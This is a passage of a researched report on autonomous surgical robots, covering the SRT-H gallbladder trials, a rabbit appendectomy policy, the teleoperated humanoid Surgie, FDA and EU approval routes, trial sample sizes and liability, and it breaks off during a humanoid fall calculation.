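Surgeons used Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot in about 3.15 million procedures in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). In all of them, a surgeon steered the instruments from a console. Musk's forecast about Optimus concerns a robot that operates without a surgeon steering it, so the most relevant experiments are those in which a robot moved by itself. Researchers have published only a handful of these, nearly all on animals or on organs taken from animals.

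### Levels of autonomy

In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, an idea that came from self-driving cars.

| Level | What the robot does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Copies the surgeon's movements | Makes every movement |
| 1, robot assistance | Steadies or guides the instruments | Keeps continuous control |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a task that the surgeon has set | Starts the task, watches and can stop it |
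| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan for the patient and carries it out | Approves the plan and supervises |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes decisions during the operation | Supervises |
| 5, full autonomy | Does the whole operation | Nothing |

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, applied a version of this scale to the 49 surgical robots they found in the US regulator's records for 2015 to 2023. They placed 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. Other authors assign the levels differently. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review, puts most commercial systems at level 0. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put robots that mill bone for an implant at level 4, whereas Lee and colleagues put one such robot at level 3.

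Gumbs and colleagues also point out that a pacemaker effectively works at level 5, because it senses, decides and acts on the patient for years with no doctor involved. A high level therefore means that the machine makes more of the decisions, not that it is more skilled, since those decisions may be simple.

For years, a few cleared machines have removed soft tissue from patients by themselves, but in work chosen to suit them. With the AquaBeam, a urologist uses ultrasound and camera images to map the part of the prostate to remove, and a robotic water jet then cuts it away. The ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles from the scalp and adjusts when the patient moves. Eye surgeons use lasers that reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. In each case, the doctor can see the tissue beforehand and set the limits, the tissue stays fairly still or the machine tracks it, and a single tool makes one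 kind of movement. None of these machines has to grasp an organ, stretch it and decide where to put a clip.

They also mostly follow rules that engineers wrote. The one-step statement for surgery requires a robot to act under its own trained policy, and none of these machines qualifies. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review of chest surgery, notes the lack of clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI on human patients. No learned policy appears to have handled soft tissue in a living person since then, so the statement remains unmet as of December 2026.

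### Seventeen steps on a pig's gallbladder

Stitching is harder than cutting along a map, because soft tissue shifts under the needle. In 2022 STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot from Johns Hopkins University, joined two ends of a living pig's bowel through keyhole cuts. It planned the stitches itself, using fluorescent markers that people had put on the tissue and an endoscope (a camera on a tube) that could see the markers and measure the surface in three dimensions. It followed hand-written rules to move from one stage to the next. According to the gastrointestinal review, this kind of work has matched or beaten experts on precision and consistency, though Periop Leader (2025) describes the conditions as highly controlled. The method is also hard to extend, since engineers would have to write new rules for each operation.

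The Johns Hopkins team then worked with colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere to replace most of those rules with imitation learning. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, trained a da Vinci research robot to do part of a gallbladder removal, an operation that American surgeons perform more than 750,000 times a year. The surgeon first exposes two thin tubes, the duct that carries bile and the artery that supplies the gallbladder. The next stage is to close each tube with three clips and cut between them. Then the surgeon peels the gallbladder off the liver. SRT-H does the clipping and cutting. It grasps the gallbladder once, and each of the eight clips and cuts that follow ends with a return to the starting position:

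1 + 2 tubes × (3 clips + 1 cut) × 2 = 17 steps

The program has two networks, much like Figure's Helix. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a planning network takes in the five latest endoscope images every three seconds. It outputs the next step in words, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, and a flag for whether something has gone wrong. If something has, it also outputs a small correction, such as "move right arm to the right". A second network turns the step or the correction into about two seconds of movement, using cameras on the instruments.

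The planner chose the right step 97 per cent of the time and set the flag correctly 95 per cent of the time, but chose the right correction only 70 per cent of the time. In a five-minute operation, it would issue 100 instructions, about three of them for the wrong step. The robot can tolerate these errors because a new instruction replaces the wrong one after three seconds. In videos on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the robot recovers each time the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once or overshoots its target, and each time the grasping tool misses the gallbladder.

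The recoveries come from the training data. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how two research assistants without clinical backgrounds, trained by a surgical resident, recorded more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. The recordings total about 20 hours, or four seconds per demonstration. The assistants could repeat steps on the same organ because they used clips that didn't lock and closed the scissors only partly until the last repetition. They also deliberately started some recordings from bad positions and then corrected them, which is the remedy for growing errors described earlier.

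SRT-H then completed all 17 steps on eight out of eight gallbladders that weren't in its training data, without human correction. Eight successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69 per cent, by the calculation given earlier. People still loaded the clips and swapped the tools, as a nurse would. In a separate comparison, the robot moved its instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly than an expert surgeon, but took nearly 41 per cent longer. Both used instruments altered not to clip or cut, so that the robot and the surgeon could work on the same organs.

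Before the robot started, a person had dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible, which is one of the stages where a surgeon's judgement matters most. Hansen and colleagues describe a third robot arm that held the gallbladder upright, a rack that supported it from below, and a clamp that kept bile from running out. While collecting the training data, the team discarded about one organ in ten because the tubes crossed or branched in unusual ways. Tissue on a rack also doesn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing. Axel Krieger, who led the work, called it a "proof of concept", according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, and that seems right.

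### An appendix in a live rabbit

*The surgeon's third hand* (2025), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes the first validation in a living animal of one system that automates several surgical tasks using only camera images. Yee and colleagues list the tasks as holding tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing clips. These are mostly an assistant's jobs, and the surgeon did the rest of the operation. Qi Dou's team trained the policies by reinforcement learning in a simulator, so the robot needed no demonstrations from surgeons.

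Yee's group, at Seoul National University Hospital and the company Rosota, went further in September 2026 by letting a policy cut living tissue with an electric current. To provide demonstrations, a surgeon removed appendixes from live rabbits by ordinary keyhole surgery, using hand-held instruments with a small sensor unit on each shaft. An instrument passing through a small cut in the skin has only four degrees of freedom, so the unit needed to measure only the shaft's tilt, spin and depth, and how far the jaws were open. The team collected 849 usable demonstrations, totaling 135 minutes, from four rabbits. They trained a diffusion policy on these and ran it on two general-purpose robot arms in four other rabbits.

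| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy completed its part | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under policy control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time with the current on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Alive after a week | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the joints stopped the left arm at the hand-over, and the surgeon finished by hand. The policy never acted there, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability, but a hospital would have to count it. By the earlier calculation, a system that works only a quarter of the time could still succeed in three cases out of four.

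These results are remarkable for 135 minutes of data, but "completed the appendectomy" describes less of the operation than it seems to. The surgeon placed the instruments near the appendix, and the policy then took 15 to 34 seconds to grip the appendix, lift it, bring in the second instrument and cut. In a patient with appendicitis, a surgeon would also have to find the appendix, which may be swollen, burst or stuck to the bowel.

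The surgeon also decided throughout which phase the operation had reached. Yee and colleagues divide the task into four phases: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut, and cutting. The policy needs the phase as an input because it receives only 0.2 seconds of images at a time, too little to show how far the operation has got. A separate network was meant to identify the phase from the endoscope video, but in the live rabbits it matched the surgeon's choice at only 24.6 per cent of the control steps, about what guessing would achieve with four phases of equal length. So the surgeon supplied the phase by pressing a key.

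The network failed because the endoscope used with the robot gave images unlike those in its training data. A rule in the program made the failure worse. Because the phases always come in the same order, the program let the prediction move forwards but never back, so a single premature jump was permanent. In an earlier test on a rabbit cadaver, the network's prediction had typically reached the last phase within about 11 seconds and stayed there. In simulation, the policy got its jaws safely onto the tissue in 13 of 16 trials when given the correct phase, and in 4 when given the network's prediction.

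Hospitals own many kinds of endoscope, so the problem of unseen conditions arises again here, where it does more harm. The phase includes the judgement that the grip is good and it is time to cut, and a person made that judgement every four to nine seconds in these operations. The robot was at level 2 on Yang's scale, and Yee and colleagues say they don't claim full autonomy.

### Low error on recordings, unsafe in motion

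Yee and colleagues first compared 31 designs to choose one. The easier way to compare policies is to hold back some demonstrations and measure how far each policy's predicted movements are from the surgeon's, which is called the offline error. The harder way is to let each policy operate, which the team did in a simulator, 16 times per design. They counted a violation whenever the instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 millimetres from the point where it enters the body and has to pivot.

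The two methods gave different results. All the designs in this table use the same image network, which its makers had pretrained on ordinary pictures, but differ in how many of its last layers the team retrained on surgery.

| Layers retrained | Offline error | Violations (of 16) | Safe approach to the tissue (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.148 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.146 | 3 | 8 |
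| 3 | 0.143 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.142 | 11 | 5 |

Offline error falls with each row down the table, while violations rise from 1 to 11, so choosing by offline error would have selected the most dangerous design. Violations alone are also a poor criterion, because a policy that does nothing never commits any. The team chose the design with one layer retrained, which reached the tissue safely most often.

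In an offline test, the policy receives only images recorded during the surgeon's good movements, so the test can't reveal the growth of small errors described earlier. Averaging the error also counts a millimetre in empty space the same as a millimetre towards an artery. Yee and colleagues don't explain why more retraining made the policy less safe. Retraining more layers may fit the network more closely to the look of one set of recordings, which helps on other recordings from the same sessions but hurts everywhere else.

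In another comparison the cause is clearer. The depth sensor on the hand-held instruments lagged about a third of a second behind the sensors for tilt and spin. A policy trained without correcting the lag had a lower offline error than one trained with the correction (0.138 versus 0.148), but it lifted the appendix in only 3 of 16 simulated trials, compared with 13 for the other policy. The held-back recordings presumably had the same lag, so the offline error didn't reflect the problem.

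These results strengthen the earlier doubt about Figure's forecast of movement errors. In surgery, developers can't certify a policy by testing it on recorded operations, however many they have. They have to let it operate, first in simulators and on dead tissue, then on animals. The simulator wasn't a perfect guide either, since the chosen design violated the pivot point in 3 of 16 simulated trials but never on the cadaver or in the live rabbits, where the shaft strayed by at most 0.84 millimetres.

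### Humanoids at the operating table

None of these robots is a humanoid. In February 2026 Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues wrote in *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* that claims of surgical capability within years lacked "empirical grounding", and that no humanoid had yet assisted a surgeon through an actual procedure, "let alone performed one". Five months later a team at the University of California San Diego published its experiment with the humanoid nicknamed Surgie in *Nature*. Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, describe the experiment differently from the news reports, which told of an operating room without doctors.

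Surgeons removed the gallbladders of two live pigs using a remotely controlled humanoid robot. They made the cuts and placed the tubes for the instruments. A senior surgeon then moved two handles at a console, and a Unitree G1, a small and inexpensive humanoid, copied the movements with keyhole instruments made for human hands. Another surgeon or a clinical fellow assisted at the bedside. UC San Diego's announcement, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, says that a pair of humanoids performed one of the operations. But according to the paper, a second humanoid held the camera and some tissue during "a brief interval" in the first operation, and people did most of the assisting in both.

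| | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon in control of the robot, total | 56 min 15 s | 31 min 59 s |
| Start to first dissection | 4 min 31 s | 2 min 12 s |
| Dissection until duct and artery were clear | 15 min 42 s | 6 min 19 s |
| Clipping, by hand | 4 min 4 s | 3 min 19 s |
| Freeing the gallbladder from the liver | 31 min 58 s | 23 min 8 s |
| Times the team set up or recalibrated the robot | 8 | 4 |
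| Pauses of more than 3 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Complications | None major | Spilled bile, bleeding from the liver |

The stages listed for the second operation add up to three minutes more than its total, so the times are approximate. The times also leave out the pauses. UC San Diego says the procedures took much longer than they would have with a dedicated surgical robot, because the team had to recalibrate several times. The robot's base drifted, the pig's breathing moved the entry points, and the robot sometimes overheated. Four members of the surgical team rated the robot's readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5 on average. Shanglei Liu, one of the surgeons, expects the delays to shrink. He recalled that the first robotic keyhole operation took six hours, and said the same procedure now takes 30 minutes.

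Liu also said that a steered humanoid is as precise as a steered surgical robot. The paper's tests support this only in part. When 18 people moved rubber rings between pegs, they made about as many errors with the humanoid as with an older da Vinci that researchers use, but they took 75 seconds instead of 43. On a standard exercise for surgeons, 13 surgeons needed 560 seconds and made 6.3 errors with the humanoid, against 118 seconds and 1.3 errors with a current da Vinci Xi. With no surgeon watching to correct it, the instrument tip strayed by about 1.3 millimetres on a straight line and by 10.4 on a circle 80 millimetres across. Surgeons did better with the humanoid than with the same instruments in their own hands, but that comparison favours the humanoid. The instruments have a wrist joint that Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *LapSurgie*, call very difficult to use without extensive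 training, and the participants had about five minutes to practise.

Because a surgeon was steering, this evidence is about the robot's body and not its judgement. It shows that a humanoid can work inside a living animal for half an hour or more, but that its reach, strength and cooling are not yet good enough. When the second pig's liver bled, a person noticed, judged how serious it was and stopped it with suction and heat. The experiment did not include a policy that could do those things. Cho and colleagues make a similar point about their own trials with steered humanoids, in which the operator met the cognitive demands "for now".

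Clipping took between 7 and 10 per cent of the surgeon's time in these two operations. If that is typical, SRT-H automates about a tenth of the surgeon's work in a gallbladder removal, and taking 41 per cent longer over it would lengthen the whole operation by no more than about 4 per cent. SRT-H does not attempt the dissection before clipping or the peeling after it, which together took most of the surgeon's time.

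Michael Yip, who leads the San Diego laboratory, argues that humanoids could bring surgery to more places, not that they will outdo surgeons. A dedicated surgical robot weighs about 1,800 pounds, and hospitals often have to refit an operating room for it. Surgie weighs 60 pounds, fits where a person stands, and costs a fraction as much, according to UC San Diego. A surgeon elsewhere could steer it in small and remote hospitals, and it could also fetch tools or clean the room. Yip's stated goal is an "autonomous surgical assistant". Access is a good reason to build such robots even if Musk's forecast fails, since a humanoid that never makes a surgical decision could still let a distant surgeon operate in a town without one.

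Assisting may also be the easier job to automate. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 160 demonstrations on a silicone pad to teach a cheap open-source arm to grasp the loose thread between a surgeon's stitches and pull it clear. Four policies each succeeded in 50 to 75 per cent of 20 trials, and most failures came from misjudging how far away the thread was. When a surgeon was sewing, the best policy succeeded on 92 per cent of the stitches. A missed grasp hurts nobody, and the surgeon can wait for the robot or offer the thread again.

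### Recordings of surgery

Surgery produces a lot of the kind of data that Goldberg says robots lack. In each da Vinci procedure, an expert steers a robot by teleoperation, which generates video and a record of the exact movements. If each procedure involves an hour of steering, the 3.15 million procedures performed in 2025 would yield 360 years of recordings, more than 150,000 times the 20 hours used to train SRT-H. That is far less than Goldberg's 100,000 years, but all of it would be recordings of surgery.

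*SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulations and the manufacturers of surgical robots often restrict the recording of the robots' movements in hospitals. Researchers can freely get video of operations, but not the movement data that goes with it. Intuitive, which makes dedicated surgical robots, is therefore the company best placed to train a control policy for surgery. A humanoid maker would have to make a deal for the data or collect its own.

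Laboratories have found three ways around the shortage, one of which is to pool their data. *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) combines recordings from many institutions and types of medical robot, and uses them to train GR00T-H, a surgical version of NVIDIA's general robot model. A film of one successful run shows GR00T-H sewing a complete stitch, including picking up the needle, passing it between the instruments and tying the knot. Yee and colleagues trained GR00T-H further on their own demonstrations, but in their simulator it never closed its jaws on the tissue in any of the 24 versions they tried. This probably understates what the model can do, because they were testing it as a rival to their own method and ran it without the phase input. Still, the result suggests that pooled surgical data doesn't yet carry over easily to a new set-up.

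Another way is to estimate the movements from video. Chen and colleagues fitted a computer model of each instrument to every frame, with errors of about 6 millimetres for a needle holder and 9.5 for scissors. They then trained three types of policy on accurate recordings from plastic models, with and without the videos. Adding the videos raised the average success rate by 41.7 percentage points for cutting a clipped tube in a pig's gallbladder, and by 23.3 points on gallbladders with unusual or poorly exposed anatomy. When the task was picking up a needle, doubling the plastic-model data instead of adding videos made results on real tissue slightly worse.

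The 41.7-point gain on the cutting task came from training with videos from the ImitateCholec recordings, which the same university had made with the same type of robot on the same kind of organ as in the test. Videos from unrelated operating rooms would probably help less. For picking up a needle, where the videos came from outside collections, the gain was 29.2 points on pig liver and gallbladder and 14.2 on chicken breast with fake blood. Chen and colleagues say that success rates on real tissue are still well short of saturation. Because π0, the general-purpose model from Physical Intelligence, did worse than the other two policies, they also suggest that general robot training may not be enough for precise surgical work. This counts against the idea that a robot good at household chores will learn surgery with little extra training. However, π0 was the best of the four policies at following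 a thread.

Yee and colleagues put sensors on the surgeon's own instruments. This method could also collect data from abdominal keyhole operations done with hand-held instruments and no robot, which made up three in four such operations in a large American sample between 2012 and 2019. Yee's group argue that a policy for live tissue has to learn from live tissue. Their evidence for this is weaker than for their other claims. They showed that training first on dead rabbits made no difference once all the live demonstrations were available, but they measured this mainly by offline error and didn't report running a policy trained only on dead tissue in a live animal.

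### How far up the ladder

| System | Tissue | What the robot did by itself | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | Live pig bowel | Planned and placed stitches | Marked the tissue, supervised |
| SRT-H | Pig gallbladders outside the body | 17 clipping and cutting steps | Dissected beforehand, loaded clips, changed tools |
| Hong Kong system | Live animal | Holding tissue, picking up gauze, clipping | The rest of the operation |
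| Seoul system | Four live rabbits | Gripping, lifting and cutting the appendix | Placed the instruments, chose each phase |
| Surgie | Two live pigs | Nothing | Steered every movement |

The first four rows show the kind of ability that the one-step statement describes, and the main difference is that the patients were animals. The Seoul and Hong Kong systems have come closest because they used a learned policy on living tissue. Nobody has shown what the one-operation statement describes, a robot working by itself from first cut to last stitch, even in an animal. The robots that act by themselves are dedicated surgical machines or pairs of fixed arms, while surgeons control all the humanoids. Musk's claim is about a humanoid operating on live tissue with a learned surgical policy, and no published experiment has tested that combination.

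### What nobody has tested

Major bleeding is the most serious gap. Kim's team poured red dye on a gallbladder, and SRT-H carried on correctly although it had never been trained on tissue that looked like that. The test is useful, but dye only changes colours. Blood from a torn artery keeps flowing over the tissue and the camera, and the surgeon has to find the source within seconds while the patient's blood pressure falls. Demonstrations of this will always be scarce, because surgeons try hard to avoid it and nobody can ethically stage it in a person.

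The Johns Hopkins team left out one pig gallbladder in ten because of unusual anatomy. If a similar share of people had it, that would be about 75,000 American patients a year for this operation alone, and the robot would have to recognise them before it placed a clip. Chen and colleagues tested the cutting step on abnormal gallbladders, but a person had already placed the clips, so the robot didn't have to work out which tube was which from scratch. These experiments also didn't include inflamed tissue or scars from earlier operations. Animal suppliers and laboratories mostly provide young, healthy animals without the problems that lead patients to have surgery.

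In the pig operations, surgeons also decided when to stop using the robot. Liang and Thareja's team wrote down beforehand that they would continue by hand if the animal became unstable, if the surgeon couldn't see or reach well enough, or if the robot couldn't finish safely. A robot working alone would have to recognize these conditions itself, and the failure of the Seoul phase predictor shows that a network can be wrong about the state of an operation without any sign of the error.

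Surgeons also decide whether to operate. Someone with gallstones and mild symptoms may do better without surgery, depending on age, heart disease, other drugs and what the patient wants. A general language model might already help discuss this with the patient. A comparison with the best surgeons would have to include this decision, since part of their skill is knowing when to advise against an operation. But every experiment described here began after a person had decided to operate.

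## What approval, trials and safety rules add to the timetable

The Chinese company MicroPort MedBot reports going further with a live animal than the teams in Seoul, Hong Kong and San Diego. In December 2025 its Toumai robot removed a pig's gallbladder under the control of an AI model trained on 23,000 recorded operations, according to Quast's *No Hands on Deck*. The robot completed 88 per cent of the steps on the first attempt and the rest with minimal correction. If those steps ran from the first cut to the last stitch, the robot did in a pig what the one-operation statement requires in patients. MedBot said the system needed more validation and safety testing before anyone used it on people. The law requires much of that testing, and it requires far less for factory robots.

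### The American route

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell, and the evidence it requires depends on the device's risk. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation by a deputy director of the FDA's surgical devices office, describes the main routes to market.

| Route | Type of device | What the company has to show | Average days to a decision |
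|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, similar to one already on sale | That the two are substantially equivalent | 126 to 132 |
| De Novo | Moderate risk, nothing similar on sale | That special rules can control the risk | 249 to 353 |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | High risk | Safety and effectiveness | 287 to 300, or 409 with a panel of outside experts |

The averages include the days companies spent answering the FDA's questions. Most come from the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2025), but the De Novo figures come from a later FDA update. The 510(k) and De Novo figures cover only surgical and infection-control devices, while the PMA figures cover all devices. The 409 figure is based on four applications. Many applications fail. The FDA granted 18 of the 32 De Novo applications from fiscal years 2023 to 2025 that its surgical office accepted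 for review.

To try a risky device on patients, a company needs a separate permission called an investigational device exemption (IDE). The application has to report earlier tests, including those on animals. According to FDA's *IDE Approval Process*, the agency can refuse if those tests are inadequate, if the study is scientifically unsound, or if the likely benefits don't outweigh the risks to the patients. The exemption takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA objects. An ethics board at each hospital must also agree, but it can review the study at the same time as the FDA. Companies often start with an early feasibility study on a few patients, use the results to change the design, and then run the larger, pivotal trial that supports the application to sell.

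A robot can therefore operate on patients long before anyone is allowed to sell it. The one-step and even the one-operation statement for surgery could come true during a trial. Widespread use, which Musk's forecast requires, also needs marketing authorisation.

### Autonomous functions and changing software

Surgical robots that a surgeon steers take the quicker FDA routes. The agency's page *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* says such a device is not really a robot, because it "cannot perform surgery without direct human control". Agler warns that a moderate-risk device may need a PMA once its maker adds autonomous functions. The FDA looks at the particular function, though, and a badly aimed camera is easier to correct than a wrong cut. The agency has already cleared Moon Surgical's Maestro, which moves the camera by itself to keep an instrument in the middle of the picture.

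Agler lists the new risks as the machine carrying out an error before anyone can interrupt it, the machine failing to adapt to unusual anatomy, and the people watching trusting it too much or losing track of what is happening. A company can address these risks with bench tests, animal studies, clinical studies and tests of how well people supervise the machine. These tests need to catch problems like the failure of the Seoul phase predictor, which worked on one endoscope but not on another.

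Learned policies also improve through updates, and a new version can behave differently. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can submit a plan that describes future changes, how it will develop and validate them, and what effect they will have. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. A robot maker could then retrain its policy on new recordings every few months, but it couldn't let each robot rewrite its own policy during the working day without validation. Adding an operation that the plan doesn't mention would presumably require a new application.

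Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, companies hire a notified body, a private organisation approved by a national authority, instead of applying to a single agency like the FDA. The notified body checks their evidence before they can put a CE mark on the device and sell it. The highest risk class includes treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient, such as closed-loop systems. A robot that judges the state of the tissue and then cuts would probably be in this class. These devices normally need a clinical investigation, so autonomy is likely to increase the evidence companies need in Europe as well.

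### Ottava and Hugo

Two steered robots have recently gone through the American approval process, so its steps can be dated. Ottava, from Johnson & Johnson, has four arms built into the operating table. Johnson & Johnson (2024) announced its IDE on 12 November 2024, and surgeons operated on the first patients in early 2025. Johnson & Johnson (2026) announced its De Novo application on 7 January 2026, and the FDA had authorised the robot by 22 July, according to Johnson & Johnson (2026). Running the trial and preparing the application took 421 days, and the review took at most 196.

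In the trial, 30 patients at six hospitals had a gastric bypass. Developments Today's *J&J advances a long-delayed robotic surgery platform* reports that surgeons finished every operation with the robot and that the study met its safety and performance goals over 30 days. By the earlier calculation, 30 successes in 30 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 90 per cent. The FDA nevertheless authorised Ottava for ten kinds of operation, including gallbladder and appendix removal. That is reasonable for a robot that a surgeon steers, because the surgeon already knows how to do the other nine. A policy trained on gastric bypasses would have no training in gallbladder removal, so an autonomous robot would probably need separate evidence for each operation. Even Ottava needed a second trial for groin hernias, and that trial is still running.

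Medtronic's Hugo went through a larger trial of 137 patients having prostate, bladder or kidney operations. Clarke (2026), in *Hugo robot-assisted surgery system launches on US market*, reports that surgeons completed 98.5 per cent of the operations without switching to another method, against a goal of 85 per cent. Serious complications within 30 days affected 3.7 per cent of prostate patients, 17.9 per cent of bladder patients and 1.9 per cent of kidney patients, below ceilings of 20, 45 and 20 per cent. Medtronic announced the results in April 2025 and the clearance in December, and a surgeon at Cleveland Clinic had performed the first commercial operation in the US by February 2026.

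Neither result shows that the robot beats surgeons using other methods. Hugo's trial compared patients' outcomes with fixed limits, some of them generous, and the FDA didn't require proof of superiority. An autonomous robot could be approved while doing no better than an average surgeon, so approval wouldn't settle Musk's claim.

Some critics think the FDA already requires too little evidence. Northeastern University School of Law (2026) published a petition asking the agency to withdraw part of a December 2025 clearance that added a type of breast removal to the uses of one da Vinci model. The petition calls the use unproven. The FDA acknowledges on its website that its clearances for operations common in cancer patients rest on 30 days of follow-up, which is too short to show whether the cancer returns.

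### How many patients a comparison needs

Injury to the bile duct is the best-known serious harm in gallbladder surgery, because a surgeon can mistake the main duct for the small one that needs clipping. Suppose that surgeons injure the duct in 0.3 per cent of patients and a robot would halve that. The formula from the discussion of Caplan's objection, with the same 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and the same 5 per cent threshold, gives

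n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.003 × 0.997 + 0.0015 × 0.9985) / (0.003 − 0.0015)²

or about 15,600 patients in each group. For any small rate p that a robot halves, this simplifies to roughly

patients in each group ≈ 47 ÷ p

so the safer surgeons already are, the harder it is to prove that a robot is safer still.

Recent figures suggest that 0.3 per cent is slightly too high for ordinary keyhole surgery. OR Manager's *Study on cholecystectomy robotic surgery raises safety concerns* (2023) reports on older Americans insured by Medicare who had their gallbladders out between 2010 and 2019. The rate was 0.2 per cent with hand-held instruments and 0.7 per cent with steered robots. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to detect a halving of the 0.2 per cent rate. If the best surgeons have a rate of 0.1 per cent, a trial comparing robots with them would need about 47,000 in each group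 to detect a halving.

At four operations a day each, 25 robots could treat 23,500 patients in 235 working days, or about a year. Recruiting patients would be harder. The two groups together would have 47,000 patients, more than 300 times as many as Hugo's trial, and each patient would have to agree to be assigned at random to a surgeon or a robot. Researchers would also need to follow the patients for months, because some injuries are discovered late.

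Hospital records cover far more patients than trials do, but they haven't settled even how steered robots compare with hand-held instruments. A study of 737,908 Medicare patients, summarised in the American College of Surgeons' *Risk of Bile Duct Injury Is Significantly Higher in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (2025), found more bile duct injuries with robots. The University of Michigan's *Bile duct injury rates higher from robotic assisted cholecystectomy* adds that this held whatever the patients' risk factors. Yet OR Manager's *Study* (2025) describes another analysis, of 844,000 urgent cases, which found similar injury rates for both methods but more complications after robotic surgery. The American College of Surgeons reports that in August 2026 a Mayo Clinic team still called the question uncertain, because earlier studies hadn't properly accounted for how diseased the gallbladders were.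 Surgeons choose which patients get the robot, which can skew these comparisons, and a trial removes that problem by assigning patients at random.

Smaller trials can answer easier questions. One option is to study a commoner outcome. Another is to show that the robot is no worse than surgeons by more than an agreed margin M. If both are in fact equally good, with rate p, the number needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / M²

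| What the trial would show | Surgeons' rate (%) | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|
| The robot halves bile duct injuries | 0.2 | 23,500 |
| The robot adds at most 0.2 percentage points of bile duct injuries | 0.2 | 7,800 |
| The robot halves a complication that is more common | 5 | 900 |
| The robot adds at most 3 percentage points of that complication | 5 | 830 |

Even a margin of 0.2 percentage points would allow the robot to injure twice as many ducts as surgeons do. A robot could also reduce common problems, such as wound infections, while cutting the wrong duct more often, and a trial of 900 patients a side would probably not detect the increase in wrong cuts. A trial of a few hundred or a few thousand patients could justify using a robot with a surgeon close by, but it couldn't establish that the robot is better than the best surgeons at avoiding the worst mistakes.

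### Who answers for a mistake

When a steered robot injures someone, American law can already hold the surgeon responsible for careless operating, the hospital for letting an untrained surgeon use the machine, and the manufacturer for a defect. Autonomy shifts responsibility towards the manufacturer, because the surgeon no longer chooses each movement. The extent of the shift depends on whether the surgeon could have stopped the error. A person takes about half a second to react, and in that time an instrument travelling at 20 millimetres a second moves 10 millimetres, more than the width of a normal bile duct. A court might find it unfair to blame the surgeon for failing to prevent an error that fast.

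In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that PMA approval protects a manufacturer from many lawsuits under state law, which 510(k) clearance mostly doesn't. PMA is the slower route, but it would therefore be legally safer for a company selling autonomous surgery. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so a developer can be liable for faulty control software even if the hardware works.

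The FDA regulates devices and generally leaves medical practice to doctors, hospitals and state licensing boards, so it has no rule on who must be in the operating room for every operation. The rules those groups set all assume that a qualified person is in charge. The FDA can also require a surgeon to supervise as a condition of approving a device. Removing the surgeon would mean changing several sets of rules, and someone would still have to finish an operation that went wrong.

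A surgeon might instead supervise several operations at once. In Hugo's trial, surgeons had to switch methods in 2 of 137 operations. If an autonomous robot needed a surgeon to take over equally often, a surgeon covering four operations at once would have to step in during about 6 per cent of sessions, and in two of the rooms during about 1 session in 800. One surgeon could treat more patients this way, but the second patient in trouble might be left bleeding until the surgeon was free. Hospitals would therefore need a reserve surgeon, much as a factory needs staff on hand to clear a stopped line.

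### Robots that are bolted down, and robots that aren't

In most countries, factory robots don't need an equivalent of FDA approval. Employers and manufacturers have to make the workplace safe, and technical standards describe accepted ways of doing that. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its first part covers the robot itself, and its second part covers how a factory installs the robot and protects the people around it. ISO published the third edition of the first part in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). According to The Robot Report, the revision added new classifications of robots and clearer guidance. European standards bodies adopted the first part a month later in place of the 2011 edition, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-1* (2025).

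The standard works well for an arm bolted to the floor. A factory can fence it off, slow it when someone approaches, limit the force of a collision, or cut the power. When the power is cut, brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is.

A humanoid on two legs falls over. It stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power turns one hazard into another. If a 1.7-metre robot toppled like a stiff pole, its head would hit the floor at

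√(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres a second

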